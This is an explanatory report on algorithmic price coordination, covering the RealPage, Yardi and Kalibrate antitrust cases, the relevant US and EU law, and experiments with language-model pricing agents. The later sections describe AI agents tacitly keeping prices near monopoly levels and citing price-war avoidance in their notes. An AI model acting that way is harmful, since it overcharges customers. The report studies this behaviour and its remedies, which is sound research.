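The FTC doesn't need to show that the other shops agreed to follow, because it relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and can apply to a firm acting alone. In 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the Nessie claim, which means only that the alleged conduct could be unlawful if the FTC proves it. The trial is scheduled for February 2027.

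### What the government alleged about RealPage

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the later settlement, the government alleged that RealPage and the landlords agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their rents. The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, or trying to, on the grounds that rivals couldn't compete without collecting similar data.

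The data allegedly included nonpublic rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage's software collected it from landlords' record-keeping programs, and YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), used it to recommend rents to competing landlords. Landlords entered data into LRO themselves, but the department says this data also included nonpublic information.

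Several features allegedly aligned rents or kept them from falling. One was automatic acceptance, which put recommended rents into effect without a manager's review. This removes an obstacle to coordination seen in Hunold and Werner's experiment, where sellers often ignored the recommended price.

Another was a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling", both calculated from competitors' rents. Recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,400, the ceiling is $1,800, and the software's forecast implies a rent of $1,330 in a slump and $1,890 in a boom, an average of $1,610. The floor raises the slump recommendation to $1,400, while the soft ceiling leaves the boom recommendation at $1,890, so the average rises to $1,645. If neighbouring buildings used the same software, rents would also fall more slowly in a slump, because each building's floor would depend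 on rents that had floors of their own.

The department also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies and nonpublic data at meetings RealPage hosted. It quoted a phrase that RealPage and landlords used, "a rising tide raises all ships," as evidence that they understood the software's purpose.

ProPublica reported that prosecutors also cited a landlord who told RealPage it had begun raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 percent within 11 months. This is weak evidence about the software's effect because it concerns one landlord, whom prosecutors presumably chose because the increase was large, and doesn't show how much neighbouring rents rose. RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

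### The settlement of November 2025

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) states that the parties consented to it without a trial, a ruling on any fact or an admission. RealPage paid no damages, according to *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software* (Rico, 2025). The table lists the main terms.

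| Subject | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Data used to recommend a rent | Only the owner's own nonpublic data and public data, with two exceptions |
| Data used to train the software | Nonpublic data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Rents in the training data | Allowed in only one model, which predicts whether tenants will accept a renewal offer |
| Local patterns in the training data | Existing models may distinguish states but nothing smaller; new models may not distinguish regions at all |
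| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set its own conditions |
| Floors and ceilings | Rents may go below the floor by the same percentage as above the ceiling; the landlord sets the percentage |
| Fully let floor plans | The feature that raises rents when a floor plan reaches its target occupancy may not use competitors' data |
| Target number of leases | RealPage may not artificially reduce it |
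| Rejected recommendations | RealPage may not require landlords to accept recommended rents or reward them for it |
| Surveys and meetings | No new surveys of competitors' nonpublic data, and no discussion of pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings |

In the example above, a landlord who lets rents go 5 percent above the ceiling must also let them go 5 percent below the floor. The software could then recommend $1,330 in the slump.

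The first exception on data helps owners of new buildings. An owner who doesn't have two years of records for the building or a comparable one may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area. The second exception allows limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024. Otherwise the ban covers even aggregated or anonymised data, according to the law firm Reed Smith, so RealPage can't comply by removing the landlords' names.

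A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months, and the government may inspect the software's code. The settlement lasts seven years unless the department ends it after four. RealPage must also help the government in its case against the remaining landlords. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, called for something tougher in its press release *DOJ's RealPage Settlement Doesn't Achieve The Corporate Crackdown Tenants Deserve* (2025). The department settled to avoid the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial.

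These terms mostly address pooled data, so they may not remove the bias described in the previous section, in which a vendor underestimates how readily tenants leave because it raises many rents at once. A building's own records can contain the same bias. If neighbouring buildings raised their rents whenever it did, few of its tenants left, and software trained only on its records will still recommend a high rent.

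The settlement's effect may also be hard to measure. RealPage said the changes were "already made or planned", so rents would not necessarily have changed suddenly after November 2025.

### What the courts have approved since

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement ended only the federal government's claims. North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's case was continuing. In September, a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal left them nothing to sue over (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

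Five of the six landlords have also settled with the Justice Department. Cortland did so in January 2025, Greystar in August, LivCor in December, Willow Bridge in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September. Pinnacle's settlement left Camden Property Trust as the only one that had not settled, Multifamily Dive reported. The judge approved the deal with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 homes, in March 2026, according to Courthouse News. Greystar and LivCor each agreed to pay nine states $7 million. The court entered LivCor's agreement with the states in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

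The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge gives the clearest account of what the government considers an agreement. Each landlord signed a licence with RealPage, supplied its data, and allegedly understood that using the software would probably align its rents with its competitors'. The department treats this as an unlawful agreement, although the statement doesn't describe landlords meeting to fix a rent. No trial has tested that theory because the defendants keep settling.

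Willow Bridge manages about 240,000 homes for many owners, some of whom compete with each other. It could therefore coordinate their rents with its own software, without RealPage. The settlement prohibits it from pooling data from different owners, even if all of them are its clients. It also bars Willow Bridge from agreeing with competing managers to use a particular pricing product, which is the kind of coordinated adoption that Harrington's test is meant to detect.

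Renters have recovered money through a separate class action in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026 the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the renters' law firms. Greystar's share was $50 million, Multifamily Dive reported. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court hasn't decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Landlords in the first group of settlements also agreed that for five years they would not supply nonpublic lease data to be pooled with competitors' data, according to Bisnow.

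Settlement amounts are a poor measure of harm. The fund comes to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million homes that RealPage's products covered in 2023, before legal costs. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate overcharges of $25 a month, so $86 equals less than four months of overcharges in a class period of seven years. But even landlords who expected to win had reason to settle, because a successful plaintiff in an American antitrust case recovers three times its losses.

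Some government claims remain. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reported that in July 2026 the Tennessee judge let five attorneys general seek fines and injunctions, but ruled that the renters' settlements barred claims on behalf of residents. One of the five, the District of Columbia's, has a separate case in a local court. Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reported new settlements there in September. The court has since cancelled the March 2027 date it had planned for a jury trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

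### A shared vendor without shared secrets

Hotel guests in Las Vegas brought a similar case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, against several hotel operators and Cendyn, the vendor of their pricing software. A federal court dismissed it in 2024, and the appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal in August 2025. By then the guests had dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn restrained competition. The appeals court disagreed because the guests hadn't alleged that the software passed confidential data between hotels, and each hotel remained free to set its own prices.

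The court was deciding whether the allegations described a violation, so it made no finding on whether the software had raised prices. Software can coordinate prices without confidential data, since a vendor that recommended €10 to both cable shops could work out that price from public information. But after *Gibson*, customers who sue over shared software in those states will need evidence of more than a common vendor, such as pooled data or a commitment to follow the recommendations.

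The cases against Yardi, another vendor of rent-setting software, show how much depends on what the code does. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss *Duffy v. Yardi*, holding that landlords could have joined a conspiracy by accepting Yardi's invitation to supply their data and use its software. If the renters proved this, the conspiracy would be illegal whatever its effect on rents. A year earlier, the judge in the Tennessee case against RealPage had ruled that the court would have to weigh the software's actual effects.

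In *Mach v. Yardi*, a California state court ruled for Yardi in 2025 without a trial. The evidence, which included the source code, showed that the software didn't use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. This is one of the few rulings on what a pricing program did. It covers only Yardi's product and doesn't contradict the allegations about RealPage, whose software worked differently.

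### New suits over fuel and air fares

On 22 June 2026, California drivers sued several fuel station operators over their use of pricing software from Kalibrate, a British company. The defendants, which include Marathon, Circle K, BP and Walmart, run more than 1,700 stations in the state. According to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*, the drivers claim that the operators handed over both confidential data and pricing decisions. The drivers also allege that Kalibrate warns stations of a "downward spiral" to discourage them from undercutting competitors, according to the Associated Press story *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (ABC News, 2026).

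A "restoration" tool allegedly helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices sharply at the same time. If so, it would solve the main problem in the fuel price cycles described earlier, where each station wants the others to raise prices first.

The drivers cite research that found such software raised prices by an average of about six cents a gallon (1.6 cents a litre), and by up to 30 cents (about eight cents a litre) where many stations use it. The larger figure is more than twice the increase that Assad and colleagues found where all local stations seemed to have adopted AI pricing. The drivers also say that each extra cent a gallon costs Californians $134 million a year, but this counts all fuel sold in the state, including at stations that don't use Kalibrate. The case is a proposed class action, and these are still allegations.

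In another newly filed case, two ticket buyers sued Delta, United, American and other airlines in Seattle in November 2026. They allege that the airlines kept fares high by sharing proprietary pricing information through a data hub run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*.

In a similar case in the 1990s, the Justice Department alleged that airlines had used ATPCO's fare database to announce planned fare increases, watch how competitors responded, and then revise or withdraw the increases. An airline could propose a higher fare without selling any tickets at that price, so a failed attempt cost it nothing. The airlines settled, again without a trial.

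### Why American law usually permits tacit collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade, so it requires at least two parties and some kind of agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it held that plaintiffs who allege that competitors behaved alike must also allege facts that suggest an agreement, such as meetings, exchanges of data, or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

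The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. A seller with few competitors can't sensibly ignore how they will respond, and it is unclear what a court could order the seller to do instead. A judge who told the cable shops to stop considering each other's reactions would in effect be ordering them to charge €8. To enforce that, the judge would need to know the shops' costs and demand, and update the order whenever these changed.

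Turner's objection is weaker when software sets prices, because a court can order a firm to change its code. In a 2018 article, Harrington proposed banning the kinds of pricing algorithm that support collusion, which authorities could identify by inspecting or testing them. But it might be hard to define what to ban, because honest sellers also respond to their rivals' prices. The rules that lead to the monopoly price in Brown and MacKay's example look just as harmless.

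Section 5 of the FTC Act might fill part of the gap, but courts have limited it. In the 1970s the FTC challenged four makers of a petrol additive over practices that made it easier to keep prices high, such as announcing price increases in advance. It didn't claim that the companies had agreed to adopt these practices. An appeals court overturned the FTC's order in 1984, holding that without an agreement the FTC had to show at least an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Amazon says it used Project Nessie to stop prices from becoming unsustainably low, and that reason could therefore matter a great deal at trial.

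### What California and New York changed

An amendment to California's antitrust law took effect in January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. The amendment prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends.

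The ban on coercion is the larger change, because it doesn't require competitors to have agreed with each other. The ban on conspiracies mostly confirms existing law, but the amendment makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs must allege a plausible agreement but needn't allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The Associated Press reported that the new law helped prepare the way for the Kalibrate suit.

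New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rental housing but goes further. It applies to software that collects information on rents or leases from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, even if the information is public. A plaintiff therefore doesn't need to prove that the landlords actually agreed with each other. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it violates free speech.

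The California and New York laws could lead to different results in the same case. Suppose a vendor collects public data on rents, recommends a rent to each landlord and lets them ignore it. Under California's law, a renter would have to prove a conspiracy or coercion, while in New York the landlords' use of the recommendations could be enough to violate the law.

### How European law treats the same conduct

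EU competition law bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, competitors knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, even if they never reach an agreement. This still requires some direct or indirect contact between them. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do. Tacit collusion through public prices is therefore usually lawful in Europe too.

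European law can be stricter about shared software. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3 percent cap on online discounts, then changed the system to apply it. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it to the authorities. Sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it.

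Like the RealPage settlement, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors distinguish between kinds of data. Firms can generally feed public data into pricing software, but a vendor that pools competitors' sensitive data in a shared tool may be organising collusion. A firm can't escape liability by blaming its algorithm, which the guidelines compare to an employee or consultant working under the firm's control.

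Since 2023, Germany's Bundeskartellamt has also been able to order remedies where nobody has broken the law, if a sector inquiry finds that competition is significantly and persistently disrupted. Such disruption could include tacit collusion. The authority doesn't have to prove an agreement, but it still faces Turner's problem of what to order.

### Two AI agents that keep prices high

Suppose both cable shops hand their pricing to AI agents. Each owner tells its agent only to maximise profit and lets it see the other shop's public price. The agents don't communicate. After a few weeks both shops charge €10, and each cuts its price whenever the other does.

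Customers pay €2 more per cable than they would under competition, but this is tacit collusion and is probably lawful in the United States and the EU. The agents' logs might not change that. If an agent wrote that it was keeping its price up to avoid a price war, the log would show that the agent understood the market, but not that it had agreed to anything. California's law wouldn't apply without a conspiracy or coercion, and New York's doesn't cover cables. The FTC could conceivably bring a case under Section 5, but the owners could point to a legitimate reason for using the agents, such as saving labour.

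The answer could change if one of the facts were different:

- **The agents exchange messages.** If one proposes €10 and the other accepts, this looks like an ordinary cartel. American courts define an agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and it is unsettled whether two programs can make one for owners who knew nothing about it. The European guidelines point towards holding the owners responsible.
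- **The shops buy their agents from the same vendor.** If the vendor pools their confidential sales data, the government could use its argument from the RealPage case. If they only share the same underlying language model, *Gibson* suggests that this isn't enough.
- **The owners find out.** An owner who notices the high prices and leaves the agent running has probably still done nothing unlawful, because American law lets people follow a competitor's price deliberately. If the owners discuss the matter and both decide to leave their agents alone, they have made an agreement.

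Whether the shops broke the law therefore depends on how they reached €10, although customers pay the same price in every version. A law that covered every version would have to define unlawful pricing without relying on agreement or contact.

### Why the cases are a selective record

These cases are a poor guide to how often pricing software raises prices, or how it does so. American plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, so they sue where they can point to a human conversation, damaging documents or a common vendor. Topkins' agreement left evidence of contact between people. RealPage licensed its software to many competing landlords, held meetings for them and advertised what the software could do. Renters began suing after ProPublica published an investigation of the company in 2022.

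Large vendors are also attractive targets because one case can cover millions of customers. A lawsuit over a local market with two fuel stations might not recover its costs, even if the overcharge per litre were much greater.

Coordination between separate programs is much less likely to reach a court. Two sellers whose software had independently stopped undercutting each other, as may have happened at some German fuel stations, would have no shared contract or emails about a plan. Customers might not notice either, since they would have no competitive price for comparison.

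The record can also make software look more harmful than it is. Plaintiffs choose the most damaging documents, and vendors' advertisements may exaggerate what their products can do. The ruling in *Mach v. Yardi* shows that a program may not work as its accusers believed. Most of the other cases have ended, or may end, before a court examines the code.

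## Experiments with language models as sellers

If two AI agents kept prices high without exchanging messages, a court would have little evidence to examine, but economists can easily simulate such a market. They choose a formula for demand, put each agent in charge of a shop and record the prices. Because they chose the formula, they also know the exact competitive price, which nobody knew for American apartment rents.

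### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers were much simpler than language models. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated current and future profit from each price it could charge after every combination of last round's prices.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a standard version that moves an entry 15 percent of the way towards a new estimate after each round. The new estimate is the profit just earned plus 95 percent of the highest entry for the next round. Suppose a cable shop's entry for charging €10 is 600. The shop charges €10 and earns €36, and the highest entry for the next round is 640. The new estimate is 36 + 0.95 × 640 = 644, so the entry rises to 606.6. Over time the table can come to reflect that price cuts lead to lower profits later, even though nothing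 in the procedure refers to competition.

Training takes a long time. A program is usually considered to have finished learning only when its preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which would take more than 11 years for a shop that repriced every hour. Economists also dispute what the results mean. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites studies in which the programs ended up at high prices because they stopped trying alternatives too early.

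A language model can set prices without first being trained in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. According to Lee, the agents reached high prices within a few dozen rounds.

### The simulated market

Most of the later experiments use this market too. Two sellers offer slightly different products that cost $1 each to supply, and each seller's sales per round are

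100 × e^((2 − own price)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of e^((2 − price)/0.25) over all sellers).

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. At the competitive price of $1.47, each seller sells 47 units and earns $22.30. At the monopoly price of about $1.93, each sells 36 units and earns $33.70. If one seller then cuts its price to $1.66, its profit rises to $41.20 and the other's falls to $20.10.

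Researchers report results as a share of the price gap and as a share of the monopoly gain. The share of the price gap is 0 percent at the competitive price and 100 percent at the monopoly price. The share of the monopoly gain measures profit on the same scale. Two sellers who both charge $1.80 have a price-gap share of about 70 percent but collect about 90 percent of the monopoly gain. Above the monopoly price of $1.93, the share of the price gap keeps rising while profits fall, so sellers who charge very high prices can earn a low share of the monopoly gain.

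*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the GPT-4 experiment in detail. Each agent was given its cost, the highest price it could charge, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. It wasn't given the demand formula and couldn't send messages. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination.

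### One sentence in the instructions

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. In the profit prompt, the researchers told agents that they "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting prompt, they encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times, with 300 rounds per run, and measured prices over the last 50 rounds.

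GPT-4 agents settled on prices above the competitive level with both prompts. Prices were clearly higher with the profit prompt, and many of those runs came close to the monopoly profit. The undercutting prompt seems to have changed which considerations the agents weighed. It gave them no new information, because agents with the profit prompt also knew that lower prices sell more.

Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. With the profit prompt, 16 of 21 runs ended above the competitive price, but only one ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, only six runs ended above the competitive price. The wording therefore affected this model's prices too, but its general tendency towards high prices was much weaker.

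The GPT-4 agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war as a reason to keep prices high, especially with the profit prompt. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested them. They rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent then chose higher prices, which shows that such notes can raise prices. Few studies of human sellers could establish this kind of causal link.

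The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. If the rival had charged ten cents less in the previous round, a GPT-4 agent charged about one cent less with the profit prompt and about a fifth of a cent less with the undercutting prompt. Under the demand formula, a seller maximizing only its current profit would have cut its price by about four cents. The agents responded less than they would have under ordinary competition, and far less than they would need to in order to meet Dorner's test of costly punishment. The prospect of a price war may still have kept prices up, even though the agents seldom started one.

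### Identical goods, and what the agent can see

Coordination is harder when customers always buy from the cheapest seller. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied such a market. In the amounts shown to the agents, a unit costs €2.00, and 1,000 customers will each pay up to €7.20. Competition should push the price to between €2.00 and €2.52. (It can stay slightly above cost because most sellers in the experiment could only change prices in steps of €0.26.)

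Conventional learning algorithms mostly competed. The team ran seven of them against each other in every combination for ten million rounds, and 25 of the 28 markets ended in the competitive range. Most of the exceptions involved one algorithm, UCB, which favours prices it hasn't tried much.

Agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview behaved differently depending on how the team connected them to the market. In one version, each agent received a list of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and posted one price per round. Two such agents kept prices almost nine-tenths of the way from cost to €7.20, and customers kept 15 percent of the benefit from trade. In another version, each agent did not receive its rival's prices but got a table of how much it had sold and earned at each of its own. It then gave a probability for each possible price, and a program drew prices from those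 probabilities for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Two of these agents soon competed the price down to near cost, and customers kept 95 percent of the benefit.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the features separately and together in the market for differentiated products, with five runs each.

| Version of the Gemini 3 Flash Preview agent | Share of the price gap |
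|---|---|
| One price per round, full history, rival's prices visible | 97% |
| Gives probabilities instead of one price | 107% |
| Sees only the last five rounds | 113% |
| Can't see the rival's prices | 56% |
| Gets a summary instead of the full history | 53% |
| Gets a summary and can't see the rival's prices | 31% |
| Same, and gives probabilities | 24% |
| Same, and decides only every 50 rounds | 14% |

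Asking for probabilities made no difference by itself. Prices fell because of the information the agents received. Individual runs varied a lot, especially when the team hid the rival's prices and changed nothing else, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

An agent that sees the sequence of prices can notice that its rival cut prices after it did, and conclude that another cut would cost it future profit. To an agent that sees only a summary, the rival's reactions look like facts about customers. Suppose the agent charges €5.90 and sells nothing because its rival charged €5.64. The summary shows only that €5.90 earned nothing, so the agent shifts towards lower prices. Its rival gets the same kind of summary and does the same. Five rounds of history are enough to show the sequence, which probably explains why a shorter history didn't help.

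The agents' notes fit this explanation. In the market for identical goods, agents with the full history discussed the rival's behaviour in 94 percent of their notes, compared with 34 percent for agents that got summaries and decided every 25 rounds. The team also wrote a simple rule to imitate the agents that got summaries. The rule mostly keeps its previous probabilities for each price, but favours prices that recently made money and avoids prices well above its current one. When this rule replaced the language model, the final price differed by only about €0.40 on average.

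Either version could be profitable for the first firm to adopt it. Against four conventional learning algorithms, the agent with summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of all profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. The agent with the full history did well against simple repricing rules. One rule raised its price after every sale and lowered it when it sold nothing. The agent began matching this rule's price in round 3, and by round 21 both charged €7.20.

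Against a rule that always undercut the last price, the agent raised its price back to €7.20 every five rounds, like the resetting software that independent sellers use on Amazon. In Musolff's illustration the resetting seller earned less than the undercutter, but here the agent earned 84 percent of the profit because it usually cut its price before the rule did. This was a single run. One learning algorithm that also used the agent's past prices exploited the agent by keeping its own price just below them, and took 71 percent of the profit.

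### Setting a high price and undercutting it

When Bichler and colleagues paired different versions of the agent, the price didn't simply settle halfway between the two. In one run where both agents could see each other's prices, the agent with the full history charged €7.20 in each of the last 100 rounds. The other, which got summaries and gave probabilities every round, matched that price two-thirds of the time and charged €6.94, one step lower, in the remaining rounds. Each agent earned €2,600 in a round when their prices matched. When the second agent undercut the first, it took every customer and earned €4,940, so it collected 66 percent of the combined profit.

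The first agent didn't retaliate, and it had good reason not to. Its third of the profit was roughly €1,700 a round, compared with the €260 it would have earned if both agents had competed the price down to €2.52.

In another run, the second agent couldn't see its rival's prices. Its own sales showed that high prices were still profitable, and it followed the first agent upwards while usually staying below it. The first agent sometimes dropped briefly below the second to win back customers, then returned to a high price. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". The price averaged €5.20 over the last 100 rounds, and the second agent earned 71 percent of the profit. Hiding prices from one seller therefore made the market less stable and lowered prices somewhat, but the market was still far from competitive.

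The team ran each of these pairings only once, and results varied considerably in other runs. With three agents that had the full history, prices moved in cycles and averaged €5.20 near the end, while with four such agents, all of them charged €7.20 from round 74. In markets with three agents, some with the full history and some with summaries, prices ended near cost. Two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, one with the full history and one with summaries, both charged €7.20 almost all the time when the model's step-by-step reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the price stayed high, but one agent took 96 percent of the profit.

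### Which differences between sellers weaken coordination

Keppo and colleagues tested whether high prices persist when sellers differ in other ways. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model, in the market with a competitive price of $1.47. They told "patient" agents to value the next round's profit at 95 percent of the current round's, and "impatient" agents to consider only the current round's profit. They ran each combination ten times. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

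| Two sellers | Average price | Share of the price gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 73% |
| Both impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 32% |
| One sees its rival's prices, the other doesn't | $1.58 | 23% |
| The 32B model and a smaller 14B version | $1.78 | 67% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 24% |

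The effect of patience roughly follows theory. If rivals answer any price cut with a permanent price war, a seller will hold the monopoly price as long as next round's money is worth at least

(profit from undercutting − profit at the monopoly price) / (profit from undercutting − competitive profit) = (41.2 − 33.7) / (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 40 percent

as much as today's. The patient agents' 95 percent is far above this threshold, and the impatient agents' zero is below it.

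Theory explains the effect of hidden prices less well. If a rival notices only one price cut in ten, the threshold rises to about 87 percent, but patient sellers would still be willing to hold the monopoly price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the sellers never reached a high price. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled on $1.60 and didn't respond when the rival tried charging more. The rival then undercut it at $1.55.

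Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevents coordination entirely, because the two never settled on similar prices. They suggest that such mismatches could explain why German fuel margins rose only where every local station adopted pricing software. But when the Q-learning program kept learning, the price was about as far above the competitive level as when one seller couldn't see its rival's prices. For both pairings of this kind, the reported price is also the lower of the two sellers' final prices, so the average customer may have paid more.

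Keppo and colleagues also tested larger markets of patient agents. Three sellers charged $2.00 on average, exactly the monopoly price for three. Four charged $1.63, and five never settled, with a lowest final price of $1.51. The paper reports these prices as 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive price, but it uses the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, to $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the sellers' prices were 46, 23 and 15 percent higher.

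### Markets with different language models

Real competitors will often use models from different companies. Lee tested this with four sellers, using the cheapest current model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All had reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds.

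| Models running the four shops | Average price | Share of the monopoly gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | $2.06 | 35% | 1 |
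| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | $1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | $1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT-5 nano agents mostly stayed close to their rivals' last prices instead of competing. In 14 of 20 runs, the price drifted far above the monopoly level, where few customers still bought. Prices were above the competitive level, but the sellers were worse off than under competition, so this wasn't coordination in any useful sense. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00, and in four runs prices stayed at that level. Each seller in those runs earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

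In the other Gemini runs and in the Claude runs, prices fell for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped changing. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. For Claude agents the figure was 18 percent, so both rarely punished undercutting. The sellers did coordinate, since they earned most of the monopoly gain, but it isn't clear that this was tacit collusion. Agents that stopped adjusting at a high price, as the learning programs in *Learning to Charge More* did, would produce much the same result.

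The starting price also helps explain the mixed markets. Gemini opened highest and stopped highest, so markets with two Gemini agents and two Claude or DeepSeek agents ended up with high prices. Gemini didn't benefit most, though. In the market it shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents $1.79. Those six cents were enough for the DeepSeek agents to collect 87 percent of the monopoly gain per seller, compared with 59 percent for the Gemini agents. Across all pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. (In the market with one of each, Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek.)

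Keppo and colleagues find that differences between sellers weaken coordination, while Lee finds no significant difference overall between mixed markets and markets with a single model. These findings seem to conflict partly because the two studies use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare each mixed pair with two patient agents, the pair most likely to coordinate. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the single-model markets it combines. By Lee's standard, the price of $1.62 for a patient and an impatient agent is almost exactly what we would expect, because the average of $1.80 for two patient agents and $1.47 for two impatient ones is $1.64. The impatient seller lowered the price, but the difference between the two sellers had no additional effect.

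The same comparison isn't possible for hidden prices, because Keppo and colleagues didn't test two agents that both lacked this information. Bichler and colleagues ran that test with another model, and prices also fell. Having less information may therefore matter more than having different information from the other agent.

Keppo and colleagues mostly changed the agents' goals, data or type of algorithm, while Lee changed only the language model. Keppo and colleagues' closest test to Lee's paired the 32B and 14B models, and prices stayed high, which agrees with Lee's results. In Lee's study, only the market with one of each model was significantly less coordinated than the comparison market, and that result depends on the statistical test. A common high price is hard to reach in that market because the four models open at different prices and one never settles.

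Even models from the same company can set different prices. Groups of four DeepSeek agents charged $1.63 in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, where they reasoned before answering, and $1.51 in Lee's, where reasoning was off. The experiments also differed in their prompts, the length of the history and the rules for ending a run, so reasoning may not be the cause. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to change as companies replace them.

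### Telling agents not to collude, and other remedies

Keppo and colleagues also told agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how to do so. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per combination. Two patient agents charged $2.31 without the instruction and $1.04 with it, close to the cost of $1.

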